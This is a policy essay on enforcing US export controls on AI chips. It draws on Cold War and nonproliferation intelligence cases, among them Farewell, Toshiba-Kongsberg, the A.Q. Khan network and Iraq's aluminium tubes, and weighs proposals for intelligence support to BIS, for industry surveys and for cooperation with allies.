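Scheduled revisions can fix much of this if the law states the threshold's purpose and lets an agency set the number. To keep a capability threshold within a factor of two of its purpose, the agency would have to revise it every seven or eight months if the trend is 3x a year, or every four or five months if it is 6x. Annual revisions may be more practical, but the threshold could be off by a factor of three to six just before each one. The SCALE Act resets its export limit every year and freezes its metrics for two years.

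The law also needs a default in case the agency misses its deadline. The threshold could then change by a modest preset factor, such as three, unless the agency publishes reasons for a different one. The agency should also be able to act early if a model below the threshold performs as well as one above it in the government's own tests, which is close to what Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

After each change, officials should publish counts under both the old and new thresholds for at least a year. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a jump in the number of controlled chips came from new purchases or from the new definition.

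## Intelligence in export control, from the Cold War to today

Most of the chip figures so far come from company accounts, customs records and commercial satellite images. Intelligence agencies can add evidence that buyers and foreign governments try to hide, such as intercepted messages, copied documents and reports from people inside a company. Export control officials have used such evidence since the Cold War, with very uneven results.

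### CoCom and the Farewell documents

In 1950 the United States and its allies began coordinating their controls on strategic exports to communist countries through CoCom, a committee in Paris. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as an informal arrangement not based on a treaty. Members agreed on secret lists of nuclear, military and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), and most exceptions for sensitive goods needed every member's consent. Each government enforced the lists itself, and CoCom could not punish a government that failed to do so. It had a permanent staff of about a dozen, and before 1976 it had no intelligence capability of its own.

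In 1974 President Nixon barred sales of the most powerful American computers to the Soviet Union. Weiss, then a White House official, ran the study behind that decision and recalls it in *Duping the Soviets* (1996). US agencies had hardly any sources on how the Soviet Union might get the technology in other ways, but they knew of some strange incidents. About a third of a 100-member Soviet farming delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another group got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island and, three days before arriving, asked to see nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm.

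Weiss and a few colleagues inferred that Moscow was running a central programme to collect Western technology, but the officials who set intelligence priorities told them there was no evidence of one.

In 1981, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated stolen technology, gave French intelligence 4,000 documents. France, which had code-named him Farewell, shared them with the United States. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology-collection arm, at ten stations in the West, and included a list of the technology Line X still wanted. According to Weiss, Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements.

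The CIA set up a centre to track technology transfer. With the Pentagon and the FBI, it also fed Line X altered products, including faulty computer chips and turbines, that would pass inspection and fail later. Weiss claimed that the deception was a great success and that the Soviets never detected it, but he had proposed it himself, so his claim should be treated with some caution. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and the expulsions are easier to confirm than Weiss's claim.

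The Soviet programme extended well beyond Line X. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence together accounted for about 70% of the most significant military-related items that Moscow acquired from the West, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites*.

Vetrov's papers recorded what the Soviet Union wanted as well as what it got, so analysts could calculate how often it succeeded. Analysts estimating how many Nvidia chips are smuggled today have no such record.

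### The machine tools from Toshiba and Kongsberg

Around 1980 the Soviet navy learned from John Walker, an American spying for the Soviet Union, that US forces could track its submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation then looked for machines that could cut smoother propellers. In 1981 it ordered four from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them.

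CoCom banned exports of machine tools with three or more such axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis model for a civilian site in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers would run simpler machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Both governments approved the exports. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg employees restored the full capability after delivery. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four smaller, five-axis machines, which it described as drilling machines.

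Japanese officials and the Pentagon disagree about how the sale came to light. In the Japanese account, an employee of a trading company involved in the deal tried to blackmail his partners and, when they didn't pay, wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the sale together from a series of clues. In one version, they began by noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Both accounts could be true, but if the letter mattered most, the West learned of its worst technology loss in years because a blackmail attempt failed, about two years after the first machines began work.

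American officials inferred that the machines had made the submarines quieter. One Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that catching up would cost the United States $25–30 billion. According to King's College London, published estimates of the damage range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range to guide a budget or a penalty.

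The inference was also partly wrong. Wrubel notes that officials came to believe the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, while the famous nine-axis ones had made propellers for aircraft carriers. The Soviet navy had begun launching quieter submarines in the late 1970s, before any of the Toshiba machines arrived. Norwegian police also found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Officials who judged Soviet capability from the eight Toshiba machines would have missed most of the trade.

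Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Both governments also moved to expand their small export-control staffs. Japan promised to raise its number of export inspectors from 34 to 80, and Norway planned to increase its six licensing officials by about half. A US government paper held by the CIA argued that this kind of cooperation would achieve more than mandatory trade sanctions, but Congress imposed sanctions in 1988.

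### A.Q. Khan's supply network

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He took designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan and used them in its bomb programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and front companies in several countries.

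Orders for the parts revealed little by themselves. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of components for a Dubai trading firm and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. American and British intelligence knew more because they had infiltrated the network. According to Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence, by 2000 British analysts had linked Khan to the supply of enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer they thought was Libya.

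In October 2003 the two governments had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Libya, already in secret talks with London and Washington, announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. It then handed over equipment and documents, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

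Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but its own records showed that it was far from having a working capability. Most of what arrived was casings, and the shipments lacked the rotors, which are the hardest parts to make. A chip analyst who counts Huawei's logic dies without checking its memory supply could similarly overestimate how many finished chips it can produce.

The agencies watched Khan's network for years before they stopped it, and it kept selling in the meantime. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in the 1970s not to arrest Khan because it wanted to follow him. If agents had moved earlier, they might have caught a few middlemen and lost sight of the rest. Investigators face the same choice with chips, because if they let a smuggler carry on to find his customers, some chips will reach those customers.

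### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, each 81 mm across and 900 mm long. Officials seized a shipment in Jordan, so analysts could examine the tubes directly. They had a better record of both the purchase and the item than chip analysts usually get.

CIA analysts concluded that the tubes Iraq sought were for centrifuges. They argued that the alloy was too strong, the tolerances too tight and the price too high for ordinary rockets, and that Iraq had tried to hide the purchase. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought rockets more likely. The tubes had the same dimensions as those in an 81 mm rocket that Iraq already made from the same alloy, and their walls were much thicker than those of a typical centrifuge rotor. The secrecy proved little, because UN sanctions prevented Iraq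 from buying the tubes freely for either purpose.

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, adopted the centrifuge explanation. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes, as did the State Department's intelligence bureau, which also doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. International inspectors reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign that the tubes were for centrifuges. The United States and its allies invaded that month. American investigators who searched Iraq afterwards concluded that the tubes had been for rockets, and that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate.

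### What a purchase can prove

Procurement records can show that someone wanted an item, and sometimes that they received it. Analysts need other evidence to judge what the item was for, and in all four cases that evidence was of a different kind.

| Case | Evidence from purchases and visits | Evidence about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Farewell | Odd delegations, orders through dummy companies | Documents from inside the KGB |
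| Toshiba-Kongsberg | Licences for two-axis machines | Visiting employees' account of a propeller being cut |
| Khan network | Orders for machine parts in Malaysia | Sources inside the network, then Libya's own records |
| Aluminium tubes | An order for 60,000 tubes | Iraq's earlier rocket production, then a search of the country |

Probability theory offers a way to decide how much a purchase should change an analyst's mind. Suppose there are two explanations, $A$ and $B$, and a piece of evidence $E$. Then

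$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the evidence is under each explanation. If Iraq would have secretly ordered strong tubes for either purpose, that fraction is close to one, and the order should hardly change the odds.

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese cloud company works mainly for the military. The company orders 10,000 AI chips. If 90% of military contractors of its size would place such an order, and 60% of ordinary cloud companies would, the fraction is 90/60, or 1.5, and the probability rises only to 27%. Then a source reports that the chips are in a building on an army base. If that would be true of 50% of military contractors and 1% of ordinary companies, the fraction is 50/1, or 50, and the probability rises to 95%. The report about the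 chips' location raises the probability far more than the order did, although it contains no new information about purchases.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and analysts who already favour one explanation tend to judge the evidence in its favour. Weiss complained of officials who forgot that a lack of evidence "does not mean it is not true", and he was right about Line X. But the same attitude did great harm in 2002, when some officials treated gaps in the evidence on Iraq as signs of concealment. Analysts can guard against this by asking in advance what each explanation predicts that the other doesn't, and then looking for it.

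### BIS and the intelligence agencies today

BIS is small for its task, with roughly 500 to 600 staff in recent years and about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 1987 the Commerce Department's export licensing office alone had 488 officials, according to figures Wrubel cites. If the dozen or so officers abroad each visited two sites a week, they could make about 1,200 checks a year, and those would have to cover aircraft parts, chemicals and machine tools as well as chips.

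A law passed in December 2023 lets the DNI lend civilian staff from the intelligence agencies to BIS. The U.S. Code's *Detail of individuals from intelligence community to Department of Commerce* requires these staff to know countries such as China and Russia and subjects such as illicit procurement, emerging technology, financial intelligence or supply chains. They keep their civil service status while on loan. The law doesn't require the DNI to send anyone, and it sets no number, provides no money and requires no report on how many people have gone.

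The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Commerce Department to lead a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce chip controls worldwide. They would watch for new diversion routes and use their findings to increase end-use checks, especially in countries without an export control officer. The plan gave few details of how this would work.

Section 606 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027, S. 4615, would set up a permanent Intelligence Community Counterintelligence Office at the Commerce Department, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report. Counterintelligence, which means protecting an organisation against foreign spies, matters at Commerce because the department holds chip companies' licence applications and customer lists. But an office with that job would not necessarily estimate China's chip stock or look for smugglers.

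### The case for ten detailees

In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former intelligence officer and a fellow at CNAS, proposes a way to use the existing law. The plan would start with about ten analysts and targeting officers who already work on computing and smuggling. They would come from agencies such as the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, and would sit alongside BIS's enforcement staff.

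BIS now gets much of its intelligence piecemeal, through emails, briefing books and phone calls. One of its units reviews information on foreign buyers, and intelligence staff join some investigations, but those teams break up when the case ends. Chung argues that a standing team could follow front companies continuously and warn licensing officers before a sale. He would house it in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which was meant to improve enforcement but mostly keeps agencies from interfering with each other's cases. The DNI's office could lend secure rooms and computers until BIS has enough of its own.

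The team could, for example, link the director of a new Malaysian buyer to a blacklisted Chinese company through bank transfers that BIS can't see. It could also work out how a smuggler would evade a draft rule, to find weak points before BIS issues it.

Chip companies may object that intelligence agencies would gain access to their trade secrets, and some might stop voluntarily reporting suspicious orders. To address this, Chung suggests separating the staff who receive companies' reports from those who work with the agencies, and having inspectors general check that the separation holds. But an analyst tracing a shipment often needs the seller's serial numbers, so complete separation would block some of the matches that make the team worth having. It would probably work better to have a narrower rule that lets analysts ask about a named foreign buyer but not browse company files.

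The agencies may object too, since they have few people who understand AI hardware. Chung notes that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center already competes for technical staff within its own agency. He thinks agency heads could arrange the transfers by memorandum, without new funding, but someone would still have to pay the salaries and replace the transferred staff.

A more serious objection is that BIS's main problem may not be a lack of information. Commerce took months to blacklist Megaspeed after other departments had backed the move, and ten more analysts would not have shortened that delay. Chung himself attributes much of the problem to Commerce, which has to both promote and restrict American exports. He hopes better intelligence would allow narrower restrictions that exporters find easier to accept. It may in some cases, but it can also show that a large and profitable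 customer is the problem.

Ten people would add about 2% to BIS's staff, so a trial would be cheap. BIS could also evaluate it easily by recording how often the team's information changed a licensing decision or led to an investigation or end-use check.

### Who can demand data from companies

Intelligence agencies can't compel Nvidia to answer a questionnaire. Section 308 of the bill, as reported by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, would write into law that the DNI has "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The CIA has been under the same restriction since 1947. Section 609 would limit the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. It would also clarify that the DNI can share intelligence with other federal agencies, so the DNI could still pass information to Commerce.

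Intelligence agencies could probably still legitimately investigate chips that a Chinese company secretly rents in Texas, but not inventory all the chips in the state. Under a law like the SCALE Act, which compares foreign chip stocks with the American total, the agencies could therefore estimate the foreign stocks, but the Commerce Department would have to supply the American figure.

Companies may still volunteer information. The Senate committee's report directs counterintelligence officials and the FBI to exchange threat information with AI developers and infrastructure providers, and to ask them about attempts to gain access to their systems by deception. These exchanges could reveal individual cases of disguised remote access, but because they are voluntary, they won't produce a reliable count.

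Commerce has two ways to compel answers. Under export control law, it can subpoena records and inspect the books of companies that handle controlled goods, and exporters must keep their records for five years. This works best when officials already have a transaction in mind. The Defense Production Act is better suited to a count, because BIS uses it to run mandatory surveys of whole industries. A company that wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a chip company, but few would want a public fight with the agency that grants their export licences. The power depends on Congress periodically renewing the act.

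A survey could ask chip designers for shipments by model, customer and quarter, and ask cloud companies for chips in service by site. Officials would have to tie the questions to the act's purpose, the capacity of American industry to support national defence. A count of domestic data centres seems to fit that purpose, but a survey designed only to set an export ceiling for China might face a legal challenge.

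Commerce tried a softer method during the chip shortage of 2021. In September it asked companies throughout the supply chain to report their stocks, orders and bottlenecks by 8 November. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel them if companies didn't cooperate. More than 150 responded. The results, published in January 2022, showed that the typical chip buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

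The request was useful for understanding a shortage, but it would have failed as a count of who holds AI chips, because companies resisted naming their main customers, the most important information for such a count. TSMC said it had not given away any customer's confidential data. Foreign companies can choose how much of such a request to answer, and a compulsory American survey would have limited force over records in Taiwan or South Korea.

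Confidentiality rules limit what officials can do with the answers. Under the Defense Production Act, an official who wilfully discloses protected survey data can go to prison, and a separate law protects trade secrets more generally. Even a published total can reveal a company's sales. If Nvidia and AMD were the only companies in a category, each could subtract its own sales from the total to get the other's. Commerce could publish broader categories and give the exact figures only to cleared analysts, but that would make the estimate harder for outsiders to check.

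### Protecting sources and working with allies

Acting on secret evidence can reveal its source. If only four people at a Chinese company knew about a purchase and BIS blocks it, the company can narrow its search for the leak to those four. Expelling the Line X officers worked well, but it also showed Moscow how much the West knew.

BIS can often refuse a licence without disclosing the intelligence behind it, but a prosecutor has to prove a case in court. Judges can approve unclassified summaries of secret documents, although the accused still has a right to a fair defence. Investigators therefore look for unclassified evidence that supports the same conclusion, such as a loan filing or a warranty record. If they can't find any, they may have to drop the case or risk exposing the source.

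Agencies can also remove the sensitive details and release the rest. Chung suggests giving exporters lists of warning signs, such as the naming habits of shell companies or common diversion routes. He cites the American disclosures about Russian forces before the invasion of Ukraine as a model. Under section 307 of S. 4615, the DNI would have to notify the congressional intelligence committees immediately after declassifying intelligence of this kind. This requirement would deter officials from quietly releasing only the evidence that suits them, and it shouldn't delay useful warnings much because the notice comes after declassification.

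Allies hold much of the missing data. Taiwan records chip exports, South Korea knows its companies' memory sales, and the Dutch government licenses lithography machines. CoCom joined such records by having the importer's government certify that a company was buying the goods and later confirm that they had arrived. For chips, a delivery certificate with serial numbers would show officials which shipments never reached their declared country. It would not catch a buyer who took delivery and then resold the chips.

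CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a poor place to discuss chip smuggling because Russia is a member. Cooperation now depends on smaller groups. Chung proposes extending the regular intelligence exchanges among the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Section 619 of S. 4615 similarly directs the DNI to work with the Five Eyes on closer intelligence cooperation with partners in the Indo-Pacific.

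Chung argues that governments will share information through intelligence channels that they would not disclose publicly for fear of Chinese retaliation or anger from their own companies. But the officials who need the information may not be allowed to see it. Singapore, for example, received only part of the information it requested from Washington about Megaspeed's chips.

Commercial rivalry also limits trust. In 1976 the United States asked CoCom to let an American company sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, because French firms were already selling similar ones. CoCom refused, since France had never admitted to the sales. Allies suspected that the United States was slow to decide on their requests in order to help its own companies. The Netherlands has a similar reason for doubt today if Washington asks it to restrict chipmaking tools while taking a 25% cut of Nvidia's sales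 to China.

### When an estimate suits someone

Every published estimate of China's chip output supports someone's argument about American export controls. The controls appear to be working if Huawei makes few chips, but if it makes many, Nvidia can argue that they only hand the Chinese market to a rival. The Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, gave one of the lowest estimates of Huawei's 2025 output. A narrower definition may explain the low figure, which doesn't show that anyone altered it, but officials never published the calculations that would settle the question.

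The tubes affair shows that estimates can go wrong without anyone ordering a false answer. In 2005 a presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence reported that it had found no case of political pressure changing an analyst's judgment, but that the climate discouraged doubt about the prevailing view. Senior officials also made stronger claims than the analysts. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", although the Energy Department's specialists had disagreed for more than a year. The public version of the October estimate acknowledged that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the government's own centrifuge experts.

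A summary should name the dissenting agency and its expertise, since a count of agencies for and against can hide the view of the people who know most. For chips, the comparable experts might be a few engineers who understand packaging yields. The AI OVERWATCH rules would let the DNI record a disagreement with Commerce, but Congress would also need to see the technical reasons for it.

Section 603 of S. 4615 would also help by turning the intelligence agencies' internal analytic standards into law. Those standards already require analysts to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and stay independent of political considerations, but they don't bind the Commerce Department. If Commerce wrote the final chip estimate, it could drop the intelligence analysts' error range unless the law required it to keep one.

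Money can also distort a licensing decision, because a government that earns a quarter of each sale has a reason to accept a low estimate of the risk. Section 807 would prohibit payments to obtain national security licences, including those under the main export control law. Whether it would stop the 25% charge on H200 sales might depend on whether an import duty counts as a payment for the licence.

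As a further check, Commerce could publish its forecast of Huawei's output in a sealed or simplified form, then compare it two years later with teardowns, company filings and any other new evidence. If its errors always favoured the policy at the time, Congress would have grounds to assign the forecasting to someone else.
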